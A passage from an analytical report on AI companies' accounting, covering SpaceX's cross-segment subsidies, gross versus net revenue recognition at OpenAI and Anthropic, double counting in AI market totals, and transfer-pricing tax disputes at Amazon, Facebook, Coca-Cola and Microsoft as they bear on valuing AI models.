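Cheaper borrowing is an easier form of support to identify. In March 2026 SpaceX borrowed $20 billion and used most of it to repay debts of X and xAI. About $10 billion of those debts had fixed interest rates between 9.5% and 12.5%, which cost nearly $1.1 billion a year. At the new loan's rate of 4.58%, interest on the same amount would cost less than $500 million a year. The new loan is short-term, which may explain part of the difference, but its lenders could also rely on the rest of SpaceX for repayment. SpaceX paid about $1.2 billion in penalties to repay the old debts early. None of this affects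 the AI segment's reported loss, because segment results exclude interest.

SpaceX also supports Starlink internally by launching its satellites at cost. Of SpaceX's 165 Falcon launches in 2025, 122 carried Starlink satellites, and the Space segment recorded no revenue from them. SpaceX adds the cost of those launches to the value of the satellites, and the Connectivity segment records it gradually as depreciation. If Space had charged $20 million above cost per launch, for example, it would have earned another $2.4 billion and reported a profit of about $1.8 billion instead of a $657 million loss. Connectivity's costs would have risen over the following years. SpaceX plans to launch AI computers into orbit, so the AI segment may eventually get launches at cost too.

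The Space segment also bears most of the cost of developing Starship, the rocket SpaceX intends to use for both the next Starlink satellites and the orbital computers. The segment spent $3.0 billion on research and development in 2025, mainly for Starship. Assigning some of that cost to the other two segments would make Space look more profitable and the others less so.

Since July 2026, Anthropic's rent may have supported Grok more than Starlink's profit has. The full rent of $3.75 billion a quarter exceeds the AI segment's operating costs in the first quarter, which were $3.3 billion. But Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* puts the segment's capital spending on equipment in the second quarter at $15.8 billion, about four times Anthropic's quarterly rent and nine times Starlink's operating profit of $1.7 billion. Some of that equipment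 will serve Anthropic and other tenants, and some will train Grok. Outsiders would need separate costs for these two activities to tell whether the rent is subsidizing Grok, but SpaceX reports them together in one segment.

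## OpenAI and Anthropic: sales through cloud companies

SpaceX's AI segment mixes model sales with advertising and rent. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, but their revenues are hard to compare because they count sales through cloud companies differently. Many businesses buy the two labs' models through a cloud company they already use, which bills them and keeps part of the money. Anthropic counts everything these customers pay as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI has counted only the share that Microsoft passed on to it. In early 2026 this difference was big enough to affect which lab appeared to be larger.

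### Principals and agents

When two companies take part in a sale, ASC 606 requires each to decide whether it is the principal or an agent. The principal controls the product or service before the customer gets it and records the full price as revenue (gross recognition). An agent only arranges for another company to supply it and records its own fee or commission (net recognition). IFRS 15 has the same test.

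A shop that buys shoes and resells them is a principal, because it owns the shoes until a customer pays for them. A website that lists another seller's shoes for a 10% commission is usually an agent. Services are harder to classify because nobody can own a service before someone performs it. A company controls a service in advance if it can direct another company to perform the service on its behalf, or if it combines the other company's work with its own to make what the customer ordered.

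For unclear cases, the rule lists three signs that a company is the principal: it is responsible to the customer if the service fails, it bears inventory risk (it loses money if it has bought or committed to buy something that no customer then wants), and it can set the price. The list does not include the size of each company's cut. None of the three signs settles the question alone, and agents sometimes have some control over prices too.

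Suppose a customer spends $100 on Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $16. As the principal, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $16 expense. If Amazon were the principal, Anthropic would be its supplier and would record $84 of revenue. Anthropic's operating profit is the same in both cases.

Its gross margin differs because Anthropic records the fees as a sales and marketing expense rather than a direct cost of the service. If running the model for this customer costs $40, Anthropic's gross profit is $60 on revenue of $100, a margin of 60%. With revenue of $84, its gross profit would be $44, a margin of 52%.

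Until April 2026, Microsoft kept $80 of every $100 that Azure customers spent on OpenAI's models and passed on $20. OpenAI treated Microsoft as the principal and recorded the $20 as revenue. Under this treatment OpenAI was a supplier rather than an agent, although most commentators call the treatment net recognition.

The table shows what happens when someone adds the two companies' revenue together. It assumes that Amazon, as the agent, records only its fee.

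| Customer spends $100 on | AI lab records | Cloud company records | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through Amazon | $100 | $16 | $116 |
| OpenAI's models through Azure, before April 2026 | $20 | $100 | $120 |
| Any model, if both companies record gross | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Claude through Amazon, if both companies record net | $84 | $16 | $100 |

The sum is too high even when the companies agree about which of them is the principal, because the smaller share appears in both sets of accounts. They may well disagree, since each company makes its own judgement with its own auditor, and the sum could then be as high as $200.

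### How each lab explains its choice

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share listing, became public on October 26. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing gives revenue of $386 million for 2024, $4.585 billion for 2025 and $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026. Details of the cloud sales had emerged a month earlier, when Reuters obtained a confidential draft. The fullest account of that draft is *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

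Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of its revenue, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in fees on those sales, or 16 cents per dollar. Reuters calculated the fee total, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

Anthropic says it is the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service. It also has its own contracts with the customers. Inventory risk is less clear, since a model has no stock that can go unsold. The nearest equivalent is computing capacity that Anthropic must pay for whether or not customers use it. At the end of 2025, it had $54.6 billion of hosting and computing commitments that it could not cancel. These commitments somewhat support its claim to be the principal, although it presumably needs some of the capacity to train new models.

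The cloud companies have a good deal of influence over these sales. They were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Anthropic warns that disputes or delays could hurt its cash flow. They can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. But a company can collect money for a service without controlling it, so Anthropic's choice looks reasonable.

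Parekh, in the newsletter *AI*, quotes the news site The Information as saying that OpenAI regards Microsoft as the principal because Microsoft directly controls the Azure service and had exclusive rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property. Anthropic holds that the cloud companies only distribute its models. Both labs could therefore be applying the same rule correctly to different contracts. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, says that even two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

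OpenAI does not use net figures for everything. It pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue but does not subtract that payment from the revenue it reports. On 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, the payment would be about $2.6 billion. Gross recognition seems right here, because someone who subscribes to ChatGPT on OpenAI's website is buying from OpenAI. Still, it would be inconsistent to subtract Anthropic's payments to cloud companies to be cautious but not subtract OpenAI's payment to Microsoft.

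OpenAI and Anthropic otherwise calculate their run rates in much the same way. OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13. Anthropic does this for usage charges, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, based on the number of active subscriptions on the day of the calculation.

### The April 2026 change

OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in April 2026. The Information reported that Azure lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and that Microsoft no longer had to give OpenAI 20% of the revenue from selling them on Azure.

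If an Azure customer now spends $100 on OpenAI's models, Microsoft still records $100, but OpenAI records nothing instead of the $20 it used to record. OpenAI's revenue could therefore fall even if Azure customers used its models just as much. The revenue OpenAI reports after April is also a worse measure of total use of its models than its earlier figures were.

The size of the loss is uncertain. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked to the press, show $303 million of revenue from Microsoft. That was 2.3% of OpenAI's revenue. If all of it came from the 20% share, Azure customers spent about $1.5 billion on OpenAI's models that year. Other estimates of Azure sales, for early 2026, are several times higher and would make the loss about 8% of OpenAI's revenue.

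The end of exclusivity may instead make OpenAI's revenue appear to grow faster than demand for its models. OpenAI can now sell its models more freely through Amazon, but when it first agreed to do so, it was unclear how it would record the revenue. If it decides that it is the principal in those sales, its recorded revenue from a customer who moves $100 of spending from Azure to Amazon will rise from zero to $100, even if the customer uses its models no more than before.

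### Three estimates of the difference

Three estimates of how much the choice between gross and net accounting matters have circulated. OpenAI reportedly argued that Anthropic's run rate of $30 billion was about $8 billion too high, though 金融界 says only that OpenAI told investors and staff the method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, also gives a figure of $8 billion, but for how much OpenAI's own run rate would rise if it recorded gross sales. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 6–10%.

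| Who made the estimate | Run rate it applies to | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anthropic's, $30bn | down about $8bn | −27% |
| A person familiar with the numbers (Semafor) | OpenAI's, about $25bn | up by as much as $8bn | up to +32% |
| A source familiar with Anthropic's finances (Axios) | Anthropic's, over $65bn | down about $4–6.5bn | −6% to −10% |

OpenAI's claim about Anthropic is almost certainly wrong if it means that net recognition would cut the run rate by $8 billion. Anthropic's cloud fees were 7.7% of its revenue in 2025, near the middle of the range Axios reported. At that rate, a run rate of $30 billion would fall by $2.3 billion. Even if every customer had bought Claude through a cloud company, a fee of about 16% would have reduced it by only $4.9 billion. With 47% of sales going through cloud companies, those companies would have to keep 57 cents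 of every dollar of those sales to reduce the run rate by $8 billion.

OpenAI may have applied the terms of its own agreement with Microsoft to Anthropic. If cloud companies kept 80% of what customers paid for Claude, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's models, $10 billion of cloud sales would produce an $8 billion reduction. Those sales would be a third of Anthropic's run rate, which is quite plausible. OpenAI may also have subtracted something else, such as free credits.

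The Semafor estimate is harder to check. If OpenAI received 20 cents of each dollar and recording sales gross would add $8 billion, customers were spending $10 billion a year on its models through partners. The leaked accounts imply only $1.5 billion on Azure in all of 2025. Sales may have grown very quickly, or OpenAI may have recorded part of its share elsewhere in the accounts, perhaps by subtracting it from what it owed Microsoft. Semafor's source said "up to" $8 billion, so the real figure may be much lower.

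Which lab was ahead in April 2026 depended on whether revenue was counted gross or net. Anthropic had just announced a gross run rate of $30 billion, and OpenAI's net run rate had been $25 billion in February. Counting both gross raises OpenAI's to as much as $33 billion and puts it ahead, while counting both net lowers Anthropic's to about $27.7 billion and leaves Anthropic ahead. OpenAI had presumably grown since February, which would make the net gap smaller. OpenAI does better in the gross comparison because its figure then includes the 80 cents per dollar that Microsoft kept, while converting to net removes only 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales from Anthropic's.

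Whether revenue is counted gross or net no longer changes which company is ahead. By the time of the Axios article, Anthropic expected its run rate to exceed $65 billion during 2026, and OpenAI expected its own to exceed $40 billion. Subtracting 6–10% from Anthropic's figure to approximate net revenue still leaves it $19–21 billion ahead. OpenAI could lead on gross revenue only if partners were selling more than $25 billion a year of its models beyond what it already counts.

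Parekh quotes leaked revenue figures for Anthropic of $381 million for 2024 and a projected $4.5 billion for 2025. Both are within 2% of the figures in the company's prospectus, although Albergotti warned that leaked figures "hardly ever match up" with what companies publish when they list their shares.

Dividing Anthropic's cloud fees by its revenue for the first half of 2026 could settle the dispute over the company. The 2025 ratio may be out of date, since the share of sales going through cloud companies had been rising quickly. The equivalent evidence for OpenAI would be how much Azure customers spent on its models before April and what share of that spending OpenAI recorded. OpenAI does not seem to have published a prospectus that would give these amounts.

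Letters between the labs and the SEC could show whether the regulator questioned either treatment. The SEC usually releases such letters after it finishes its review. It released SpaceX's on July 13, 2026, the month after the company listed. Anthropic had no share price or trading date on November 11, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026), so the SEC has probably not released its letters yet. The distribution agreements would be better evidence because they set out who is responsible to the customer and who can change the price.

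### Adding the companies together

Estimating how much the world spends on AI requires adding up many companies' revenue, which can count the same customer payment several times. Dubach's analysis, published in May 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to deal with this problem. It covers 68 companies and tries to reconcile the four totals for 2025, which range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion.

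The four totals differ much less in the amounts they include for the models themselves. Menlo Ventures' $37 billion includes $12.5 billion that American businesses spent on access to models, while Gartner's $1.478 trillion includes $14.2 billion for generative AI models worldwide. Both of these model figures may be low, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $17.7 billion in 2025, although that includes consumer subscriptions.

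Dubach's own total comes from the sellers' side, and he grades each figure by its source. Grade A covers segment results in SEC filings, B covers dollar amounts executives give on earnings calls, and C covers AI revenue that a company mentions without giving an amount. D covers press releases and journalism with named sources, E covers remarks by chief executives and founders, and F covers companies' own classifications and outside estimates. Grades A and B add up to $63.2 billion on his narrower count. Adding C and D brings the total to about $87 billion, adding E brings it to $109 billion, and adding F brings it to $123 billion.

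The grades measure how reliable an amount is, not whether it comes from AI. SpaceX's AI segment would get an A, even though most of its 2025 revenue was advertising on X. A company can also move up the scale without selling anything more. Dubach put Anthropic in grade E because its figures came from executives' remarks, but its prospectus now contains audited annual accounts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for that quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Adding Anthropic alone would roughly double Dubach's total for grades A and B.

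To avoid double counting, Dubach first removes sales of AI chips, because the cloud companies buy the chips to sell computing to their customers. This reduces the total from about $386 billion to $131 billion. He then removes roughly $11 billion he says Microsoft and OpenAI both count, and $7 billion that Amazon and Anthropic both count. That would leave $113 billion rather than $123 billion. The difference is probably the $9.3 billion he adds for hardware makers and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, after removing their own overlaps.

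Dubach applies one assumption about principals and agents to every company. He acknowledges that it may not match a given company's accounting, and it clearly doesn't match OpenAI's. He describes the $11 billion as sales of OpenAI's models on Azure that also appear in OpenAI's $25 billion run rate. But OpenAI recorded only 20% of those sales, so the overlap was about $2.2 billion, and the April change has since reduced it to zero. By subtracting all $11 billion, Dubach removes $8.8 billion that only Microsoft had counted.

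The $7 billion for Amazon and Anthropic could be right or far too high, depending on what it measures. Dubach calls it "Anthropic inference", which means running Claude to answer customers' requests. If this is what Amazon's customers paid for Claude, and Amazon records only its fee, the overlap is about $1.1 billion. If it is what Anthropic paid Amazon for the computers that run Claude, the whole $7 billion may appear twice, in Anthropic's revenue from customers and in Amazon's revenue from Anthropic.

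Dubach leaves out a potentially larger overlap between OpenAI's revenue and Microsoft's. In its 2026 fiscal year, Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in payments for computing and shared revenue. If Microsoft's AI run rate includes all of that, customers' payments to OpenAI are counted again when OpenAI passes the money on to Microsoft. The table shows Dubach's total under different assumptions.

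| What is subtracted | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubach's amounts | $11bn | $7bn | $123bn |
| Only the share of each resale that both companies record | $2.2bn | $1.1bn | about $138bn |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and $7bn for Amazon | $24.1bn | $7bn | about $110bn |

The lowest total probably subtracts too much. OpenAI paid Microsoft about half of its $34 billion in costs for 2025. That was more than OpenAI's entire revenue, so investors must have provided some of the money. Including the revenue Microsoft received from investors' money isn't double counting, because no customer had paid that money to OpenAI first. But that revenue isn't evidence that customers want AI either, so a forecaster would leave it out when measuring demand and keep it when measuring spending on computing.

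Dubach subtracts the same overlaps from his A and B total, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged in those grades in May 2026, when both were private companies that held no earnings calls. If the total excludes their revenue, Microsoft's and Amazon's revenue has nothing to overlap with. The $63.2 billion may therefore be up to $18 billion too low.

The choice of dates matters more than any of these corrections. Dubach compares his total with figures for 2025, but he uses run rates from early 2026 for OpenAI ($25 billion) and Anthropic ($19 billion). Their combined revenue in 2025 was $26 billion lower than these run rates, a gap larger than the $18 billion he removes for double counting. Dubach acknowledges that his total is a run rate and that revenue for the year was much lower.

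Companies that build products on other companies' models create further overlaps, which Dubach doesn't appear to remove. Cursor, a programming tool, had annualized revenue of $2.7 billion in spring 2026 and bought models from Anthropic, among others. Its gross margin was −23% in the quarter that ended in January, so it spent $1.23 on supplying its service for every dollar customers paid. If most of that went to model developers, nearly all of Cursor's revenue appeared again in theirs. Microsoft was also on course to spend $500 million a year on Anthropic's models, partly for GitHub Copilot.

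A more reliable method is to subtract from each company's revenue what it pays other companies on the list. If Anthropic also pays Amazon $40 to run the model for the customer who spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic records $100 and Amazon records $56, for a total of $156. Subtracting its payments to Amazon leaves Anthropic with $44, and the two companies' figures then add up to the $100 that the customer spent. This works whichever company is the principal, so it doesn't depend on a uniform assumption like Dubach's. However, it requires knowing what the companies pay one another, which they rarely publish.

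## Tax disputes over internal prices: Amazon, Facebook and Coca-Cola

Payments between two subsidiaries of one group are even harder for outsiders to see than payments between AI companies, because the group sets the price itself and leaves the payment out of its published revenue. Tax authorities see these prices, and when they challenge one in court, the judge's opinion often sets out the forecasts and assumptions behind it. These cases are therefore some of the best public evidence on how companies value technology they have never sold.

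When an American company licenses software to its Irish subsidiary, the transfer price is taxable income in the United States and a cost in Ireland, so a lower price leaves more of the profit in Ireland. Moving $100 million of profit from a country with a 35% tax rate to one with a 12.5% rate saves the group $22.5 million.

American law lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reassign income between companies with the same owner if the prices they charge each other are not at arm's length, meaning what unrelated companies would charge. Unrelated companies rarely make identical deals, so the regulations allow comparisons with similar ones. For very profitable technology, even similar deals "simply do not occur in normal business settings", according to the U.S. Tax Court's 2025 Facebook opinion (*United States Tax Court Reports*).

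### Four methods applied to one research unit

Suppose a research subsidiary spends $100 million a year developing a program. A sales subsidiary in another country sells the program to outside customers for $500 million and has $150 million of its own costs. The fee that the sales subsidiary pays for the program is the research subsidiary's only revenue.

The most direct method is the comparable uncontrolled price, which is what unrelated companies pay for something similar. If outsiders license similar software for 30% of sales, the fee is $150 million. Under the cost-plus method, the research unit charges its costs plus a markup typical of independent contractors. With a 10% markup, it receives $110 million.

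The comparable profits method assigns the company with the simpler job, here the sales subsidiary, the profit that similar independent firms earn. If independent distributors earn 10% on their costs, the sales subsidiary keeps $15 million in profit and pays the remaining $335 million to the research unit. A profit split divides the two companies' combined profit of $250 million according to what each contributed. If the research unit contributed 60%, it receives $150 million in profit plus its costs, for a total payment of $250 million.

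The last column of the table assumes that outside sales and the sales subsidiary's costs both double.

| Method | Research unit's revenue when outside sales are $500m | When outside sales are $1,000m |
|---|---|---|
| Cost plus 10% | $110m | $110m |
| Comparable price, 30% of sales | $150m | $300m |
| Profit split, 60% | $250m | $460m |
| Comparable profits | $335m | $670m |

The research unit's revenue varies threefold in the first column and sixfold in the second, though customers pay the same amount in every row. Cost plus suits a contractor that gets paid whether or not the product sells, which is roughly how DeepMind's fees to other Alphabet companies work. A profit split makes more sense when both companies own something unusual and both would lose money if the product failed. The choice of method therefore depends largely on which subsidiary bore the risk, which a group can usually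 specify in its internal contracts.

American rules also allow cost sharing. The parent and the subsidiary pay for future development together, in proportion to the benefit each expects, and each owns the results in its own territory, so the subsidiary doesn't have to license each new version. The subsidiary must also make a buy-in payment for the existing technology. The continuing payments are fairly easy to work out because they start from actual spending. The buy-in has to be estimated because nobody has sold the existing technology, and a low estimate lets the company move many years of profit abroad cheaply.

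### Amazon's European business

Amazon moved its European business under a new Luxembourg company in 2005 and 2006. According to *Amazon.com, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Callahan, 2019), a tax firm priced the existing website technology, trademarks and customer information at $254.5 million. The Luxembourg company would pay this over seven years, which made it worth $217 million at the start. The IRS calculated $3.6 billion, which it later reduced to $3.468 billion. After a six-week trial with thirty expert witnesses, the Tax Court arrived at about $779 million in 2017, and the appeals court upheld that decision in 2019.

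Most of the disagreement was about what Amazon had transferred. Amazon valued three groups of assets separately. The IRS valued almost the whole European business and subtracted its physical assets, so the IRS's figure included trained staff, goodwill and the chance to enter new markets. The courts held that the rules of the time required payment only for assets that Amazon could have sold independently, such as a trademark, and not for its "culture of innovation".

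The two sides also disagreed about how long the assets would last. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that Amazon assumed seven years, while the IRS assumed that the assets would earn money forever. At a discount rate of 15% (the amount by which future money is marked down each year for delay and risk), $100 million a year is worth $416 million if it stops after seven years and $667 million if it never stops. That difference is far too small to explain a gap of more than thirteenfold. A cutoff matters more for a fast-growing business, because most of its profit comes later, but the broader list of assets was probably at least as important.

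Amazon would have a weaker case today, because regulations from 2009 and a law from 2017 widened what a subsidiary has to pay for. Callahan writes that under either one there is "no doubt" that the IRS would have been right about what to include in that payment.

### Facebook's forecast

Facebook made a similar arrangement with its Irish subsidiary in September 2010, under the 2009 regulations. The parent kept the United States and Canada, and the Irish company got the rest of the world. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), Facebook valued what it handed over at $6.3 billion, while the IRS's final valuation was $19.945 billion. The IRS had first valued it at $13.88 billion in 2016, then raised that to as much as $21.15 billion a month before the trial, a difference of more than $7 billion.

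The court accepted the IRS's approach, called the income method. It starts with the profit that the Irish company could expect from its territory, then subtracts an ordinary return for the work the company does itself, such as selling advertisements, and for its share of future development costs. The rest goes to the American parent as the buy-in. But the court rejected several of the IRS's numbers. With the court's numbers, the buy-in came to $7.8 billion, according to Weaver's *A Tale of Two Wins*, a note from an American accounting firm.

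| | Facebook at trial | IRS | Tax Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue forecast for 2013 | $8.1bn | $10.0bn | $8.1bn |
| Discount rate | about 19–20% | 14.44% | 17.7% |
| Irish company's return for selling ads | 21.3% of revenue | 8% on top of costs | 13.9% on top of costs |
| Value of the buy-in | $6.3bn | $19.9bn | $7.8bn |

Both forecasts came from the same internal plan. Facebook's finance team had projected about $8 billion in revenue for 2013 from advertising and in-app payments. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted a target of $10 billion, so the team added $1.9 billion of "Other Revenue" that was not tied to any product. The plan included almost no costs for this revenue, so the revenue had a 94% profit margin and an outsized effect on the buy-in.

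The IRS had a reasonable argument for the higher figure. Facebook had called it the base case, shown it to its board and outside investors, and told the IRS in 2013 that it was the most likely outcome. The court still preferred the testimony of the people who had made the forecast. It also noted that an investment bank considering buying Facebook shares had cut the $10 billion by nearly a third for its own analysis. Facebook's actual revenue in 2013 was $7.9 billion.

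The discount rate also had a large effect. Both sides expected profits to continue long after 2020, when the detailed projections stopped. If those later profits grow by 3% a year, their value in 2010 is about 41% lower with a discount rate of 17.7% than with one of 14.44%. The experts based their rates on different groups of companies, and one group included Build-A-Bear Workshop, a chain of toy shops. The court said it was "fishing through the record" for a rate between 16.95% and 18.49%. It chose 17.7%, which was close to the midpoint and matched the rate in Facebook's original tax paperwork.

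One of the U.S. Tax Court's corrections went against Facebook. The court rejected the IRS expert's subtraction of $9.8 billion for companies that Facebook might buy later, which raised the value. It also upheld the regulations and the IRS's method for increasing the Irish company's share of development costs.

Facebook originally divided its $6.3 billion between technology ($1.7 billion), its relationships with users, advertisers and app developers ($4.1 billion), and its brand ($0.5 billion). One of its experts later put the technology at $3.2 billion and the relationships at $5.4 billion. The court valued everything together, so the case produced no official figure for the technology alone. A company adding an AI model to a product that already has a billion users would also struggle to decide how much of the resulting profit comes from the model.

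Facebook, now called Meta, and the IRS were still arguing over how to apply the ruling in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *New Meta Tax Fight Debuts IRS Transfer Pricing ‘Double Tap’* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Fights $16 Billion Deficiency on Heels of Tax Court Ruling* (2025) reports that Meta had also just filed a new petition against $16 billion of tax and penalties for 2017 to 2019. The IRS is now relying on periodic adjustments, which let it increase payments afterwards if the subsidiary earns much more from the technology than expected. Meta objects that the court has already valued the same technology, according to *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case* (Moses, 2026).

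### Coca-Cola's foreign factories

Coca-Cola's dispute is about royalties instead of a buy-in. The American parent owned the brands, and foreign subsidiaries made the concentrate that bottlers turn into drinks. In 1996, the parent and the IRS settled an earlier dispute with a formula known as 10-50-50. Each subsidiary kept profit equal to 10% of its sales and split the remaining profit equally with the parent.

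Coca-Cola kept using the formula, but for 2007 to 2009 the IRS switched to the comparable profits method. The IRS compared the factories with independent Coca-Cola bottlers, assigned the factories a similar return on the assets they used, and allocated the remaining profit to the parent. The Tax Court accepted this approach in 2020, as Thomson Reuters explains.

To see how much the change can matter, suppose a factory has sales of $500 million, assets of $200 million, and $250 million of profit before paying the parent. Under 10-50-50, it keeps $50 million (10% of sales) plus half of the remaining $200 million, for a total of $150 million, and the parent gets $100 million. If the factory is instead assigned the same return on assets as bottlers, and that return is 20%, it keeps $40 million and the parent gets $210 million.

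The bottlers aren't perfect comparables, since they do a different job, but they sell the same drinks. The method needs only a reasonable estimate of what the simpler business should earn, so no one has to find a brand like Coca-Cola's. Its weakness is that it assigns all the unusual profit to the other company, which is fair only if the simpler business has no valuable assets of its own. Coca-Cola's foreign subsidiaries had also invested in marketing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?*.

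The ruling moved $9 billion of income to the American parent and added $2.7 billion of tax. Coca-Cola deposited $6 billion, including interest, to stop more interest from building up, and appealed after the Tax Court entered its final decision in August 2024 (Wolters Kluwer's *Will Coca-Cola’s $9 Billion Transfer Pricing Tax Court Loss Be Overturned*). Applying the same method to later years could cost another $14 billion, bringing the total at stake to about $20 billion.

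Coca-Cola's main argument on appeal is that the IRS retroactively abandoned a formula the company had relied on for years. The IRS replies that the 1996 settlement covered only earlier years. *Coca-Cola takes its fight with the IRS to federal appeals court* (Revell, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the case was going before judges in Miami. The judges questioned both sides about whether the IRS had acted arbitrarily, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Judges Question Coke's View Of IRS As Arbitrary*, and do not seem to have ruled yet.

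Coca-Cola also relies on 3M's October 2025 win in another appeals court. *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports the government's argument that the 3M ruling should not decide this case. That ruling concerned royalties that Brazilian law had barred a subsidiary from paying, so it could help Coca-Cola with its Brazilian income but would not show that bottlers are the wrong comparison.

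### Microsoft's $28.9 billion

The largest of these disputes has produced no court opinion. Microsoft disclosed in October 2023 that the IRS wanted another $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, before penalties and interest, mainly because of Microsoft's transfer prices. At the 35% US corporate tax rate of those years, that implies the IRS thinks Microsoft should have reported about $83 billion more profit in the United States. Microsoft said that tax it had already paid under the 2017 tax law could reduce the bill by up to $10 billion.

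Microsoft said in its annual report for the year to June 2025 that it was still contesting the claim through the IRS's appeals office and did not expect a final resolution within twelve months. The case does not seem to have reached court since then. Without a court opinion, outsiders can't check which assumptions account for the $28.9 billion, though they can make that check in the Facebook case.

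### How much profit companies shift

Tax authorities choose which companies to challenge, so court cases are weak evidence of how often companies set internal prices to avoid tax. In *Knocking on Tax Haven's Door*, Davies and co-authors (2018) used French customs and company data for 1999 to compare the prices that exporters charged their own foreign affiliates with the prices they charged unrelated buyers. Prices to affiliates were lower where foreign taxes were lower, which leaves more of the profit abroad. They estimated that this cost France about 1% of its corporate tax revenue. Most of the loss came from 450 companies exporting to ten tax havens, and they found almost no sign of tax avoidance in exports to other countries.

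Bernard, Jensen and Schott (2006) found a similar pattern in American export records. The gap between the prices exporters charged outsiders and those they charged affiliates was wider for exports to countries with lower taxes. It was also wider for differentiated products than for commodities, which makes sense because a tax inspector can look up the market price of a commodity such as wheat. AI models are more like differentiated products than commodities.

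Both studies cover physical goods, not software licences or cost sharing, so they probably miss the channel that mattered most at Amazon and Facebook. Estimates that include every channel are much higher. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinationals moved about 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. That figure includes shifting through internal loans as well as internal prices, and it depends on how profitable haven subsidiaries would have been without shifting. Blouin and Robinson (2020) showed that some estimates based on American data were far too high because they counted the same profit twice when one foreign subsidiary owned another.

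### What carries over to AI models

These disputes affected the companies' tax, and therefore their profit after tax and the cash they had to spend, but not how much customers paid them. Facebook's revenue in 2011 was $3.7 billion whether its Irish subsidiary owed $6 billion or $20 billion for the technology. A forecaster can ignore the rulings when using a group's revenue from outside customers, but not when using the accounts of a single subsidiary such as DeepMind.

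The valuation problems do carry over, and useful life may be even harder to settle for a model than for Amazon's website. Developers replace their models quickly, but each new model draws on the code, data and experience behind the last. Suppose a model earns $1 billion in profit in its first year and the discount rate is 20%. Its value then depends on which of three defensible assumptions is used for later years. If the model is worthless after the first year, its value is about $0.8 billion. If the share of its successors' profit due to the original model halves each year and total profit stays flat, its value is $1.4 billion. If the share halves but total profit doubles each year, the original still accounts for $1 billion a year and its value is $5 billion.

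Like Facebook's "Other Revenue", much of the value that investors see in AI companies comes from products nobody has designed yet. Under the Tax Court's reasoning, a subsidiary buying into a model should pay for expected improvements to existing products, but not for revenue that management merely hopes to find. This distinction will be difficult to draw for a general-purpose model, because its developer may reasonably expect new uses without being able to list them.

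Coca-Cola's method suits AI groups in which a subsidiary only resells access to a model. The subsidiary's profit can be set by comparison with what independent resellers earn, and the developer gets the rest. The method would work poorly for dividing profit between Gemini and Google Search, because Search has its own users, advertisers and technology, so neither is the simpler business. A profit split would probably be necessary, along with some way of choosing the percentages.

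AI developers have an advantage over Facebook in 2010 because they sell access to their models to outsiders every day, and those sales can supply a comparable price when another part of the group uses the model. Suppose a search division processes 1 quadrillion tokens a year. At an outside list price of $1 per million tokens, it would pay $1 billion. If the largest outside customers get a 60% discount, the same discount would reduce the fee to $400 million. If running the model costs 20 cents per million tokens, a fee of cost plus 10% would be $220 million. The discounted price is the best of the three if the search division buys on a similar scale and needs a similar service.

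The Facebook case shows how similar an outside sale must be to an internal one before its price can serve as a benchmark. Facebook paid independent resellers a 30% commission to sell its advertisements in some countries, and its expert used that rate to work out what the Irish company should earn. Although this was a real price between unrelated companies for selling the same product, the court rejected the comparison because the resellers worked in small markets with large advertisers and couldn't use Facebook's main sales tool. The price outside customers pay for an AI model may likewise be a poor benchmark for an internal division, which may get a customised model or supply data that helps to improve it.

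Large contracts between independent companies are more useful than list prices. Microsoft's purchases of Anthropic's models for GitHub Copilot, for example, show what a big software company pays to put another company's model in its product. Microsoft's old 80/20 split with OpenAI is weaker evidence because Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI.

Even a perfect price for access to a model would not determine the buy-in, which is what a subsidiary pays for existing technology when it joins a cost-sharing arrangement. A customer who pays per token gets answers from a finished model, while the subsidiary gets the right to use the technology in its territory and build successors from it. Sales of access can help forecast how much that right will earn, but the company and the tax authority could still dispute the technology's useful life and the discount rate.

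## Archer-Daniels-Midland and IBM: disputes over which business earned what

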